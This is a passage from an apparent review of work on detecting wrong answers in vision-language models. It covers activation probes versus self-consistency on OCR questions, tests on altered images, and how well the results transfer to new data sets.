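A model's internal activations may contain information about errors that is not apparent from its answer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in two vision-language models that answer questions about text in pictures and videos. Their best method averages each layer's latent representation over the answer's tokens and trains a small network, or probe, on it to predict whether the answer is right. The probes for the five best layers then vote. Training them requires answers labelled right or wrong, which the latent distances used with image classifiers do not. Once trained, the probes add little computation to generating a single answer, whereas self-consistency used five generated answers.

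The self-consistency score compared answers character by character, because a near match in meaning is not enough when reading a sign. However, "50 mph" and "60 mph" agree in five of six characters, so this dangerous disagreement lowers the score only to 0.83.

The probes made the right choice between answering and abstaining in 75.0% of cases with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, against 64.6% for self-consistency. With Gemma3-12B the figures were 72.7% and 71.4%. For Qwen on OCRBench v2, the broadest of the four data sets, the published figures imply that self-consistency gave wrong answers to 2% of all questions and needlessly refused 30%, while the probes gave wrong answers to 9% and needlessly refused 12%. The probes made fewer mistakes in total, but at these thresholds self-consistency would be better for a user who considers one wrong answer worse than three needless refusals.

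Yao and colleagues then took probes trained on ordinary pictures from one data set, HierText, and tested them on four altered versions:

- white boxes covered the text
- Gaussian noise degraded the picture (they call this test "blur")
- the question asked about text that was not there
- the model's answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure"

The probes averaged 82.5% correct decisions, and they did better than on the original pictures in seven of eight combinations of model and alteration. This shows that they react to several sources of error they weren't trained on. But when the text is covered or doesn't exist, nearly every answer is wrong, so a system that always refuses would also score very well. In the last test, a probe may respond to the words of doubt themselves. A stricter test would mix altered and readable pictures and count needless refusals on the readable ones.

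The probes did less well on data sets they had not been trained on, averaging 61% correct decisions against 68% for self-consistency. Self-consistency did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and training set. The exception was Qwen with probes trained on OCRBench v2, so varied training data may help. A second kind of probe, based on how strongly the model attends to the picture, beat self-consistency for both models when trained on OCRBench v2.

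### Which findings carry over from image classifiers

Some of these results match earlier ones. Averaging over altered inputs made overconfident safety scores more reliable, as ensembles do for overconfident classifiers. Disagreement was a weaker signal for abstention than the entropy of the average prediction, much as Jaeger and colleagues found on wildlife photographs. Recalibration worked best on data similar to the data used to fit it. The VL-Uncertainty tests also support the rule that a probe should not damage the object in question, though only on one model and one small benchmark.

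These experiments all test whether an answer is right, and none tests the detection of new classes, which was the main use of test-time corruption with image classifiers. The closest equivalent is a question about missing text, but there the question doesn't match the picture, and the input itself isn't of an unfamiliar kind. The experiments also don't show whether training on paraphrases makes a later rewording probe less informative, as training on AugMix seemed to do for PRO on CIFAR-10. They don't compare random rewordings with ones chosen to lower confidence either. Yao and colleagues read the representation of a corrupted input but don't measure how far corruption moves it. That shift could be compared with the change in the answer, using the same model and blurred pictures.
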